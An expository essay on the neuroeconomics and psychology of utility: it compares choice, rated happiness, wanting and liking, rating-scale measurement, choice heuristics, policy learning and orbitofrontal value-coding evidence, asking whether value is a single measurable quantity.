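So even for something as simple as pain, people don't always choose what feels best overall. This result depends very little on the discomfort scale, because it requires only that the last 30 seconds were unpleasant. That makes it better evidence than a comparison of two discomfort totals would be.

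It is less clear that the students made a mistake. Ariely and Loewenstein note that people prefer improving sequences in many areas, including payments and holidays, so some students may have cared about how the trial ended. They might also have wanted a better memory of it. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (2025) treats memories themselves as a possible source of utility, and considers choices such as one between an hour of past pain that you can remember and ten hours that you can't. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that such preferences explain the cold-water choices. None of the students mentioned an advantage of the longer trial, and the researchers don't believe that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept their hand in the water.

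Some evidence supports their view. When people compare written descriptions of a short and a long trial side by side, they almost always choose the short one. When they rate the descriptions one at a time, most rate the long trial better. If they had a settled preference for better endings, they should also choose the long trial when they compare the two.

The experiment doesn't count against the as-if reading, since a student who chooses the longer trial can be described as ranking it higher. It also fits the encoded reading fairly well. The students nearly always chose the trial they remembered as less uncomfortable, so a stored value may have driven the choice, but that value reflected their memory of the trial, which was a poor record of the pain.

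### Expected happiness and choice

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) studied larger decisions in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* They surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and Cornell students. One question compared a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night with one that paid $140,000 but allowed only six hours. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which would make them happier, or more satisfied with life. There were 13 such scenarios, though nobody saw all of them.

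The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average. Agreement was much higher for small decisions than for big ones, as the results from the Cornell students show. Those results leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Decision | Answers agreed | Most common disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | No clear pattern |
| Visit family or save the airfare | 83% | Happier with family, would save the money (12%) |
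| More sleep or more pay | 75% | Happier with sleep, would take the pay (23%) |
| Selective college or more sociable one | 75% | Happier at the sociable one, would choose the selective one (22%) |
| Follow a passion or a practical career | 62% | Happier with the passion, would choose the career (35%) |

Only 1% of the students expected to be happier with the better-paid job but would have chosen sleep. Carelessness alone should have produced disagreements in both directions about equally often. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

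Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect 11 other parts of their lives. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice. But among options they expected to make them equally happy, students tended to choose those that offered more sense of purpose, control over their lives, happiness for their families or social status. Only 7% said that any mismatch between their two answers was a mistake. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* suggests that scientists who call such choices errors may be misinterpreting what people want.

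Asking the same people both questions probably exaggerated the difference. When separate groups answered one question each, the average gap between the percentages for choice and for happiness shrank from 10.8 points to 7.4.

The 83% figure also overstates the agreement in another way. Suppose Omar would take a tiring job for an extra $30,000 a year, but thinks it would make him happier only if it paid an extra $70,000. His answers agree if we ask about $20,000 or $100,000, and conflict only if we ask about an amount between $30,000 and $70,000. Benjamin and colleagues tried three incomes in one scenario. About 12% of people gave conflicting answers at any one income, but 22% did so for at least one of the three. Two methods can therefore rank most pairs the same way and still give different values for how much things are worth.

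The choices were hypothetical, and the happiness was only predicted, which people can be bad at. In earlier experiments that Kahneman and colleagues cite, people couldn't predict how their liking for ice cream, yogurt or a piece of music would change over a week of repeatedly eating or hearing it. When a choice and a prediction disagree, we can't tell from that alone which is closer to the happiness the person would actually feel.

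Time to think may also matter. Cabanac and Bonniot-Cabanac (2007), in *Decision making*, asked people to rate how pleasant it was to read responses to political and social problems, and later to choose between them. People mostly chose the responses they had rated as pleasant, but did so less often when they answered at leisure or tried to be rational.

### Wanting without liking

Omar can give reasons for taking a job he won't enjoy, but people with an addiction pursue things that they neither enjoy much nor think they should have. Robinson and Berridge proposed an explanation in 1993, which they review in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). They argue that brain systems using dopamine, a chemical messenger, make people want rewards, while other circuits produce the pleasure of getting them. In their theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems of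 vulnerable people more sensitive, so a cue such as the sight of a syringe triggers a stronger urge even though the drug is no more enjoyable. According to *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026), these urges can persist for years after a person stops taking the drug, and can grow even while the pleasure declines.

Much of the evidence comes from rats. Rats and human babies relax their faces and lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and researchers treat these reactions as signs of liking. *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* (2020) notes that rats still show these reactions after extensive damage to their dopamine neurons. In studies reviewed in *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015), rats with raised dopamine ran more eagerly towards sweet food and worked harder for it, but their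 liking reactions didn't reliably change.

The 2020 paper compares wanting and liking to decision and experienced utility. The comparison is useful but a little too neat, because decision utility covers everything that affects a choice. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, uses "wanting" in quotation marks to mean only the urge that a cue triggers, as distinct from a considered desire. Someone trying to give up cocaine can have a strong urge to take it, expect little pleasure from it, and sincerely want to stop. We could therefore assign cocaine three different values for this person, depending on whether we measured the urge, the expected pleasure, or the considered desire.

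Berridge also warns that people can't always report the reactions that influence them. In one experiment, thirsty people saw happy, angry or neutral faces too briefly to notice them. Those who saw happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and offered to pay more for it, than those who saw neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither happy nor angry faces changed how people rated their mood, so asking them how they felt would not have revealed whatever changed the drink's value to them.

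Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, thinks researchers have overemphasized the separation between wanting and liking. On his theory, the brain specifies a reward such as sweet food once, and this accounts for both the effort to get it and the pleasure of receiving it. A brain that regularly made animals work for things they didn't enjoy would be oddly designed. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (2019) likewise suggests that wanting and liking should rise and fall together in most situations, with addiction as the main exception.

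Both views could be right about ordinary meals. If wanting and liking usually have the same source, either can measure how much Maya values cake. But they are still separate quantities if a drug can change one without changing the other. Brain damage can also separate ratings from choices. Some patients, after eating their fill of a food, rate it as healthy people would but keep choosing it.

### Whether a rating is a measurement

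Even if we knew which feeling to ask about, a rating out of ten might give us only a ranking. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang made this objection in "The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales" (2019). Suppose everyone in one town rates their happiness at 5, while in another town half the people say 3 and half say 6. The first town has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if the true amounts of happiness behind answers of 3, 5 and 6 are 3, 5 and 10, the second town is happier on average, 6.5 against 5.

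Both scales put everyone's answers in the same order, so the answers can't show which scale is right. The conclusion is safe only if one town does at least as well as the other at every level of the scale. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known questions in happiness research and found that the data never met this condition. They could reverse the standard results by stretching the scale in ways they considered plausible.

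The same problem arises within one person's life. If Nadia rates every day in the country at 5, and her days in the city alternate between 3 and 6, her ratings don't determine where she is happier overall. Kahneman and colleagues allowed for this with the function v, but their theorem shows only that some such function exists.

In 2023, Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer proposed recording how long people take to answer as a partial solution. Someone whose happiness is close to the border between "pretty happy" and "very happy" should hesitate, while someone far above it should answer quickly. In their online survey, response times contradicted some of the usual statistical assumptions about happiness but broadly supported the usual conclusions. Response times provide information about distances that the answers alone don't contain, though we still have to assume how hesitation relates to distance.

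Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether satisfaction ratings predicted what people did next. They used surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for 20 to 34 years. Each year people rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health. Kaiser and Oswald then checked who moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital in the following year.

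People who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave. In nine of the 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted these events better than a set of facts about the person, including income, education, family and employment. Many of the margins were tiny. For moving house in Germany, the model with the rating explained 9.1% of the variation, and the model with the other facts explained 8.9%. Still, it is impressive that one number did as well as all those facts together. The pattern also held when Kaiser and Oswald compared the same person in different years, so it doesn't just reflect lasting differences between cheerful and gloomy people.

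They also found that each step down the scale raised the chance of leaving by a fairly similar amount, though steps near the bottom tended to matter more. The steps could still be unequal amounts of feeling, if people responded to those feelings unevenly in a way that cancelled this out. A straight line was also a good fit mainly where most of the answers were, between 7 and 10 in Germany and Australia and between 4 and 7 in Britain, and many gentle curves look straight over so short a range.

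Similar lines appear for homes, jobs and health in three countries, which makes cancelling out a less plausible explanation because it would have to happen each time. Kaiser and Oswald's results therefore make equal steps more plausible but do not prove them. Kaiser and Oswald concede that feelings have no units and that nobody knows how people pick their numbers. *Rating scales institutionalise a network of logical errors and conceptual problems* (2022) makes the broader objection that psychologists often assign numbers to answers and treat this as measurement. The objection is fair for an untested scale but weaker for one that predicts who will leave their job. It remains unclear whether the numbers measure an amount or only put feelings in order.

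### What agreement would look like

For utility to be as well supported as the electron, independent ways of measuring it would have to give the same numbers once we fix the zero and the unit. Maya's gambles put tart at 0.75 on a scale with fruit salad at 0 and cake at 1. If she also rates her pleasure while eating them, and gives fruit salad 2, tart 6.5 and cake 8, then tart is 4.5/6, or 0.75, of the way from fruit salad to cake. If she would pay 1 euro for fruit salad, 4 for tart and 5 for cake, we get 0.75 again, assuming that each euro matters equally to her.

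With three desserts, a match across the three methods could easily be a coincidence, because we use two of the desserts to fix the zero and the unit, leaving only one number to compare. With ten desserts, there would be eight. If all eight matched, within the error we find when repeating each method, chance would be a poor explanation.

The numbers could still match just because Maya remembers her ratings and names prices to fit them. Some of the students in Benjamin and colleagues' study admitted trying to keep their answers consistent. We could reduce this risk by measuring on different days and using signs of pleasure that she doesn't control. We could also give her two slices of tart before the test. If all the methods measure one quantity, the tart's number should fall by the same amount on each of them, and the cake's numbers should still match.

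Nobody has found agreement this close across the range of things people care about. The best evidence so far is that people's ratings, predictions and choices often put options in the same order, and that satisfaction ratings predict some important actions. But people can choose one bet over another and still put a higher price on the one they rejected, extra pain can make people remember an experience as less unpleasant, and changes in dopamine can alter how hard an animal works for food without altering its liking reactions. Random error doesn't explain these differences, because they are consistently in the same direction in each case.

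A single quantity more plausibly explains choices among a narrow set of familiar options. When the students compared an apple with an orange, little besides enjoyment was at stake, and they would almost always choose the one they expected to make them happier. A choice between careers also involves money, status, family and purpose, and people can care about these without expecting them to bring pleasure.

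## Models of how people reach a choice

Many neuroeconomists think the brain places unlike goods on a single internal scale, a common currency, and that people choose whichever good scores higher. On this view, when a student takes an orange instead of an apple because she expects to enjoy it more, her brain has scored both fruits, even if she never gave either a number herself. One argument for this view, which Sripada labels the "How else?" argument, is that a common currency requires much less storage. Someone who kept a separate exchange rate for every pair of 100 goods would need 4,950 rates, and would have to revise 99 of them whenever one good got better or worse. With a common currency, she would need 100 numbers and would revise only one.

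Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, reply that people often need neither. A thirsty person offered an orange or a car may take the orange, and a person who has to get somewhere takes the car, without working out what either is worth. If two goods are so alike that only a careful valuation could separate them, the choice hardly matters, and a person can pick at random or repeat the last choice. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can compute values when it has to, but they doubt that it usually does. Their argument depends on people having other ways to choose sensibly.

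### One reason at a time

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that ignores some of the available information. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed one for choosing between two gambles that can't lose money:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the gamble with the better one.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the worst outcome. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the smaller chance.
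3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

Suppose Ravi can have 3,000 euros for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000. The worst outcomes of the two options are 3,000 and nothing, a difference of 3,000. The heuristic compares this difference with a tenth of the largest prize, which is 400, rounded to 500 because people tend to think in round numbers. The difference is far bigger than 500, so Ravi takes the certain 3,000 and ignores everything else.

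If both chances of winning are divided by four, the worst outcome is still nothing in both gambles, and the chances of getting nothing are 75% and 80%. Ravi finds these too close to choose between, so he compares the top prizes and picks the 4,000. This is the common ratio effect, which prospect theory explains with decision weights. Ravi makes his choice without multiplying a prize by a chance or giving either gamble an overall value.

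The same three steps produce Tversky's circle. Neighbouring gambles in that experiment differed by only about 4 percentage points in their chances of winning, too little to settle the choice at the second step, but the two at the ends differed by about 17, enough to do so. A theory that gives each gamble one fixed number can't produce this circle.

The heuristic can also make very bad predictions. Between 10 euros for certain and a 99% chance of 100 euros, the worst outcomes differ by exactly a tenth of the top prize, so the heuristic predicts that Ravi will take the 10 euros. Brandstätter and colleagues avoid such predictions by restricting the heuristic to difficult choices, in which the average payoffs are similar. But then Ravi has to recognise which choices are difficult. One suggestion is that he only checks whether either option is better in every respect, but that check would miss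 this case, because the gamble might pay nothing. He apparently has to register, at least roughly, that the gamble is worth far more.

The heuristic's record of predicting choices is mixed. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, 2013) reports that across 260 problems it predicted the majority's choice better than cumulative prospect theory, two similar theories and ten other heuristics. But another comparison found that cumulative prospect theory predicted individuals' choices better, and several studies found that people respond to information the heuristic ignores.

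### What people look at before they choose

A heuristic also predicts the order in which people look things up. Pachur and colleagues gave 40 students in Berlin 24 pairs of gambles, with each prize and probability hidden in a box on the screen that the students clicked to open. Someone who multiplies each prize by its probability and adds the results should mostly move between the boxes of one gamble, while someone who uses the priority heuristic should more often move from a feature of one gamble to the same feature of the other.

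| Move to the next box | Multiplying and adding | Priority heuristic | Random clicking | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a prize to its own probability, or back | 57% | 42–50% | 14% | 35–38% |
| Elsewhere in the same gamble | 29% | 20–25% | 29% | 17–19% |
| To the same feature of the other gamble | 14% | 25–33% | 14% | 23–26% |

The students' moves were closer to the heuristic's predictions in every row. But when Pachur and colleagues combined the moves into one index of search by gamble or by feature, the score was not far from what random clicking would produce. Neither theory was a good fit for how often the students opened each box. For example, they looked at the largest outcomes slightly more often than the smallest, although the heuristic begins with the smallest. In a second experiment, people seemed to rely more on the heuristic in difficult problems and to make more trade-offs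 in easy ones.

Hayden and Niv cite other laboratory studies in which people preferred to uncover one attribute of all the options before going on to the next. Omar, choosing between his flats, would compare all the journeys to work and then all the floor areas. This counts against the idea that he values flat X, then flat Y, and then compares the two totals, but it doesn't rule out totals altogether. In the version of decision field theory for options with several attributes, people also compare one attribute at a time, but they add up the advantages as they go. Omar's eye movements alone therefore wouldn't show whether he was adding.

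We could try to find out by making flat Y larger and larger while leaving both journeys alone. If Omar adds, enough extra space will make up for the longer journey, whereas no amount will change his mind if he decides by the journey alone. But *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* (Piantadosi and Hayden, 2015) describes a rule that would lead to the same switch without adding. The person finds the attribute on which the options differ most and chooses the option that is better on it. Once flat Y is big enough, floor area becomes that attribute and Omar switches. He needs some way to judge whether 20 minutes is a bigger difference than 40 square metres, but he never gives either flat an overall score.

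### Choosing by rank

Decision by sampling, which Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006, requires even less. To judge a sum of money, a person compares it with a few other sums that come to mind and counts how many it exceeds. Suppose Ravi remembers sums of 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 30, 60 and 150 euros. A prize of 25 euros exceeds five of the eight, 50 exceeds six, 100 exceeds seven and 200 exceeds all of them. Each doubling of the prize adds only one to the count, so a utility function fitted to Ravi's choices would flatten as the prizes grew. It would flatten because Ravi comes across small sums more often than large ones, not because he has such a curve in his head.

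He can judge probabilities the same way, by comparing them with others he remembers. In one version of the model, he chooses the first option to win a certain number of comparisons.

The fitted curve should change when different sums come to mind. If Ravi has just been looking at jackets that cost 70, 80 and 90 euros, he has 11 sums to compare a prize with. A prize of 50 is still larger than six of them, but 100 is now larger than ten. The step from 50 to 100 has grown from one eighth of the scale to four elevenths, almost three times as much, although Ravi's wealth hasn't changed.

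Hayden and Niv class this as a model that does without values. Sripada also treats it as a rival to a common currency, because a rank shows which option is better but not by how much. That is true of each comparison but less clearly true of the totals, since an option that wins ten of 11 comparisons is better by a definite amount than one that wins six. If Ravi's brain keeps such totals while he chooses, they serve much the same purpose as values, but he constructs them on the spot from whatever he happens to remember.

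### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv's preferred alternative is that people learn a policy directly. They take the idea from reinforcement learning, in which some methods estimate the value of each action and others only adjust how likely the learner is to take it.

Suppose Maya can press four buttons, which give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. In actor-critic learning, one part of the system, the critic, keeps a running estimate of how much juice she gets per press, on average, from this set of buttons. The other part, the actor, keeps a weight for each button that determines how readily she presses it. After each press, that button's weight goes up if she got more juice than the critic's estimate and down if she got less.

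At first Maya presses at random and gets 2.25 drops on average. Three drops is better than that, so the weights of the third and fourth buttons rise while those of the other two fall. As she presses the better buttons more often, the estimate climbs towards 3. If she happens to press the third button more than the fourth, its weight has more chances to rise, which makes her press it even more. The weights can end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0.

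Maya now gets as much juice as anyone could, but we can't recover the buttons' values from her weights. The fourth button has the same weight as the first, although it gives three times as much juice. If the third button broke, someone who had stored the four values would go straight to the fourth button, while Maya would have to start experimenting again.

Two experiments with people are central to Hayden and Niv's case. In the first, *Signals in human striatum are appropriate for policy update* (Li and Daw, 2011), participants chose between two options and then saw what each had paid. Both payments influenced their next choice. Brain scans showed that activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain important for learning from rewards, moved in opposite directions with the reward they got and the reward they missed. This activity didn't depend on how much reward they had expected. A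 system that learned a separate value for each option would need to compare each reward with the expected one, whereas a system that learned only which option to favour could use the difference between the two rewards.

Later work makes the result less clear. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* also found a striatal signal that followed the difference between the two rewards. But the signal fell as the expected difference rose, so expectations did matter. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* found signs of actor-critic learning alongside separate learning of action values. In an animal conditioning experiment, *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* found that direct policy learning explained behaviour better than value learning. People may well learn in both ways.

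*Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015) reports the second experiment. Twenty-eight participants learned about pairs of abstract symbols. In a reward pair, one symbol won 50 cents 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time. In a punishment pair, one symbol lost 50 cents 25% of the time and the other 75% of the time. Afterwards the researchers mixed up the pairs and asked participants to pick the more valuable symbol.

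The less rewarding symbol in the reward pair was worth 12.5 cents on average, and the less punishing symbol in the punishment pair was worth minus 12.5 cents. Yet across all the new pairings, participants picked the less punishing symbol more often than the less rewarding one. This happened only with symbols from pairs where they had seen the results of both options while learning. Hayden and Niv attribute it to policy learning, meaning that participants had got used to choosing the less punishing symbol and avoiding the less rewarding one, and kept doing so in the new pairings.

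But habit alone doesn't explain the rest of the data. While learning, participants chose the better symbol about equally often in reward and punishment pairs. If they had learned only what to press, they should have liked the better symbols from both kinds of pair equally in the final test, but they clearly preferred the one that won money. Palminteri and colleagues conclude that people learned values relative to what each pair usually paid.

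The reward pair paid 25 cents on average and the punishment pair minus 25. According to the fitted model, participants learned only about two thirds of that gap, so the learned averages would be roughly 17 and minus 17. Subtracting each pair's learned average gives the less rewarding symbol a value of about −4.5 cents and the less punishing one about +4.5, which reverses their order. The best symbol in the reward pair has a value of about 20, well above both. The experiment is therefore good evidence against fixed values and fairly good evidence against a pure policy. Hayden and Niv could still say that values of this kind aren't a common currency as they define it, because a symbol's value depends on which symbol it was paired with.

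### Value before the choice, or one level up

Sripada's reply accepts most of these mechanisms but finds a role for value in how they learn. While Maya was learning, the amount of juice determined how far each weight moved. If some buttons had given warmth or safety instead, the learning method would have needed a single number for how good each result was to adjust the weights. So Maya used a common currency to learn, even though she doesn't consult one when she presses the button. Skipping that step when she chooses saves time, which is why such methods suit routine movements.

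Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement learning in a sense presupposes a common scale for rewards, though not one with all the properties that economists expect. The remaining disagreement is about what happens at the moment of choice. Suppose Nadia learned to eat cake at nine because she slept well afterwards, and one evening a friend tells her there is coffee in it. If she has only a policy, she will eat the cake and lie awake, perhaps for several nights, before the habit weakens. If she considers what the cake will lead to, she can refuse it at once. Most people can do this at least some of the time, so they must have more than a policy.

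A habit and a plan can disagree. In Sripada's example, a planning system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a learned policy recommends B without assigning values. The two outputs share no common scale, so they can't be compared directly. Sripada proposes that the brain can instead put a value on following each system, based on how accurate, fast and tiring it has been.

For example, suppose Nadia gets the right answer 90% of the time by planning and 70% of the time by habit, and the effort of planning reduces its value by 1. If the right answer is worth 10, planning is worth 9 − 1 = 8 and habit is worth 7, so she should plan. If the right answer is worth only 4, planning is worth 3.6 − 1 = 2.6 and habit is worth 2.8, so she should follow the habit.

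There is some evidence that people do this. Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman found that people planned more when the stakes were higher, but only in tasks where planning improved their results. If people simply planned more whenever a lot of money was at stake, they would have done so in both kinds of task. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths similarly found that a model in which people learn how well each strategy works for the time it takes fitted their choice of heuristic better than three simpler models.

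Sripada concedes that once someone has picked a heuristic, they don't choose directly by the value of the options. If Ravi uses the priority heuristic because it has served him well, his brain may hold a value for the heuristic, but it still holds none for an 80% chance of 4,000 euros. He would then have something like a utility function for ways of deciding, but not for the gambles themselves.

### Scores that change with the menu

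Sripada thinks people can choose by value even if decoys and other influences make their choices inconsistent, and that to deny this is to confuse two theories. In expected utility theory, a utility function summarises a person's preferences, so there can't be one if the preferences conflict. In a theory of mechanism, values produce the preferences. The brain has to assemble each value from attention, memory and comparisons, and any of these can vary with the situation, so the resulting preferences can conflict.

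In his example, an employer chooses between two job candidates. A has the better personality and B the better work ethic, and each gets the job half the time. Then a third candidate, S, is added who is very similar to A. When the employer focuses on work ethic, B still wins. When the employer focuses on personality, A and S are both far ahead of B and split the wins. B is still chosen half the time, while A's share drops to about a quarter.

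This pattern is less of a problem for utility functions than Sripada suggests, because an employer who switched between two rankings from day to day would also produce it. Omar's decoy is harder to explain with utility functions, since no mixture of rankings could make flat Y more popular when flat Z joins the list. But a simple mechanism can. Suppose Omar compares the flats two at a time on each attribute and gives each winner a point. With only X and Y, each gets one point, X for the journey and Y for the space, and he breaks the tie in favour of X. Flat Z has a longer journey and less space than Y, but more space than X. With Z on the list, X gets two points and Y gets three, so he chooses Y.

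Omar now takes Y because it has the highest score. The flats' scores cause his choice on both occasions, even though no fixed set of scores fits both choices. Omar's brain contains a procedure that scores the flats on a particular list, and the scores may be different for the next list, so the procedure isn't a utility function that simply assigns a number to each flat.

### Whether the revised view can still be wrong

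These refinements make a common currency easier to defend, perhaps too easy. If Omar has no values when he chooses, a defender can say he may have had them when he was learning. If he uses a heuristic, he may have picked it for its value, and if he contradicts himself, his values may have shifted. Sripada answers that the view makes empirical claims. It would be false wherever good evidence showed that people choose by fixed rules, ranks or some other method, and false as a whole if research overturned all or most of the mechanisms it relies on. Sripada also grants that the evidence for several of these mechanisms is not decisive.

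Some of the claims are testable. If Kool, Gershman and Cushman's participants had planned more whenever the stakes rose, that would have counted against the idea that people weigh the effort of planning against its benefits. Omar's points system can be tested too. Suppose we replace Z with a flat that is 25 minutes from work and has 35 square metres, which is worse than X in both respects. X should then get three points and Y two, so the system would be wrong if people moved towards Y.

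The claim about learning is much harder to refute. Sripada argues that all reinforcement learning methods use a common currency, because they all learn from a reward expressed as a single number. If so, Li and Daw's results would have supported the view whichever way they came out. To count against it, an experiment would have to show that people learn without such a number, for instance by coming to favour whatever they have done most often, regardless of how it turned out. Some researchers explain habits this way, so the claim can be tested, but most of the experiments in the dispute don't test it.

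The view is therefore falsifiable if its defenders specify in advance when the brain computes a value and what it assigns that value to. For example, they might claim that Omar's brain scores each flat while he is choosing and that he takes the one with the highest score, which could be false. A vaguer claim, that value plays some part in how Omar came to choose as he does, could hardly be false, since it would apply to anyone who had ever learned from a reward. Only the first claim, if true, would establish the encoded reading for his choice of flat.

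## Brain recordings that track value

If Omar's brain scores each flat while he is choosing, some of its activity should rise and fall with the scores. To look for that activity, researchers first have to estimate the scores, usually from choices. They offer a person or an animal many pairs of options, work out how much of one good makes up for the loss of another, and check whether activity in any neurons or brain areas tracks the resulting values. Recording single neurons means putting electrodes into the brain, so most of this evidence comes from monkeys.

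### Pricing one juice in units of another

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) let monkeys choose between two juices in varying amounts. In one case, a monkey was indifferent between one unit of juice A and about four units of juice B, which they wrote as V(A) = 4.1V(B). Writing it this way assumes that value rises in proportion to amount, so that two units of A are worth 8.2 units of B.

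They recorded from 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, the area of the frontal lobe above the eyes, and found three kinds of response:

- Offer value neurons follow the value of one of the juices on offer, whether or not the monkey takes it.
- Chosen value neurons follow the value of whatever the monkey takes.
- Taste neurons respond differently depending on which juice the monkey takes, regardless of the amount.

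The chosen value neurons are the most striking, because their activity depends on the exchange rate between the juices. Here is what the monkey should choose from six possible offers:

| Offer | Choice | Units of juice chosen | Value chosen, in units of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 A or 1 B | 3 A | 3 | 12.3 |
| 2 A or 1 B | 2 A | 2 | 8.2 |
| 1 A or 2 B | 1 A | 1 | 4.1 |
| 1 A or 3 B | 1 A | 1 | 4.1 |
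| 1 A or 6 B | 6 B | 6 | 6 |
| 1 A or 10 B | 10 B | 10 | 10 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the chosen value falls, levels off and rises again. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found neurons whose firing followed this U shape. The amount of juice chosen also follows a U, but a neuron that tracked amount would respond most to the ten units of B, while one that tracked value would respond most to the three units of A.

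An offer value neuron for juice A is weaker evidence. If value is proportional to amount, the neuron might just be responding to the amount of A. To separate the two, we have to change the juice's value without changing its amount. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, did this with monkeys choosing between bundles that each contained two rewards. As the monkeys drank, they tired of one reward faster than the other, and their choices and the responses of orbitofrontal neurons shifted accordingly. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* found that neurons responding to the smell associated with a juice responded less once the animal had drunk its fill of that juice.

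Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) add in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* that the three kinds of response explained the recordings better than alternatives such as the total value of the two juices or the difference between them. The neurons' responses also didn't depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to choose it, so the neurons weren't just preparing a movement.

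Other experiments used goods that are harder to compare than two juices. Karli Watson and Michael Platt found that male macaques would give up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and that orbitofrontal neurons tracked the value implied by this trade-off. A common currency would be useful for this kind of comparison. But the findings don't extend to rats. In their orbitofrontal cortex, one group of neurons tracks the amount of food and another tracks the delay before it arrives, with no sign of a combined value.

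Even in monkeys, Hayden and Niv point out, most orbitofrontal neurons show no relation to value, and some fire less as value rises.

### The same juice beside different alternatives

Maya's circular preferences among the desserts could come from stored values only if at least one dessert's value to her depended on which other dessert it was offered with.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*, tested whether neurons in monkeys respond differently to a juice depending on which other juice is offered with it. They used three juices and mixed the three possible pairs within a session. A neuron that responded to juice B typically responded the same way whether the other juice was A or C. They suggested that transitive choice may originate in individual neurons.

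In 1999, by contrast, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz had reported that some neurons in monkeys responded weakly to reward B when the alternative was the better reward A, and strongly when the alternative was the worse reward C. Hayden and Niv think the simplest explanation is that the activity of these neurons reflects which of two options the animal prefers. In that case, the activity is the result of a comparison, and we still don't know what the brain compared.

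Padoa-Schioppa and Cai instead favor the explanation that the neurons adapt to the range of values on offer. Suppose a neuron can add at most 20 spikes per second to its background firing. If the largest offer of B is four units, each unit can add five spikes. If the largest offer is ten units, each can add only two. Four units of B then produce 20 extra spikes in the first setting and eight in the second. But within each setting, the response still grows in proportion to the amount, which wouldn't happen if the neuron registered only whether B was the better option.

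Full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials, which may explain why the two experiments disagreed. Tremblay and Schultz presented each pair of rewards in its own block of trials, so the neurons had time to adjust. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad mixed the pairs, so the range of values stayed much the same from trial to trial. A neuron's firing can therefore be unaffected by the other option in a particular choice and still depend on what the monkey has seen over the past few minutes.

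This makes the firing rate hard to read as a value. In the example, ten extra spikes stand for two units of B in one setting and five units in the other. It could also distort choices. Suppose a monkey simply compares the firing of its neurons for A with the firing of its neurons for B, and the largest offer of A doubles while the offers of B stay the same. Each unit of A now produces half as many extra spikes, so the monkey would accept about two units of B in place of one of A, instead of four. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* found that changing the range did not change monkeys' preferences, and concluded that the brain corrects for the adaptation at a later step. If so, a fixed number for each good would have to come from the offer value neurons together with whatever corrects them, not from those neurons alone.

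The activity can also change during a single choice. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (2019), Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues showed monkeys two options one after the other. When the second appeared, the activity of many neurons tracked the difference in value between the two. Hayden and Niv cite similar results, and note that even the response to the first option partly reflects how likely the animal is to choose it.

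### Scans and electrodes in people

Most human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 fMRI studies totaling 3,857 participants. The studies were small, with a median of 17 participants, so the combined analysis is much more informative than any one of them.

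Bartra and colleagues wanted to separate value from salience, meaning how much something stands out or excites a person. If an experiment offers only rewards, we can't tell the two apart, because a prize of 50 euros is both more valuable and more exciting than a prize of 5. Including losses helps because a possible loss of 50 euros is exciting but has a low value. A brain area that tracks value should be least active for large losses, while one that tracks salience should be active for both large gains and large losses.

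Several areas seemed to fit the second pattern, including the anterior insula, a fold of cortex towards the side of the brain. Two areas fitted the first pattern: the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobe, and the front of the ventral striatum. Both were more active when people were deciding about better options and when they received better outcomes. They also responded to money and to other rewards such as food and drink. Bartra and colleagues call these two areas a valuation system.

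These results reliably show where value-related activity occurs but not how strong it is, because the method only counts how many studies reported an effect near each point in the brain. Activity in the same place for food and money also doesn't prove that there is a common currency. The smallest region a scan can distinguish contains a huge number of neurons, some of which might respond only to food and others only to money. Even if the same neurons responded to both, a common currency would require them to respond equally to a snack and a sum of money that the person values equally.

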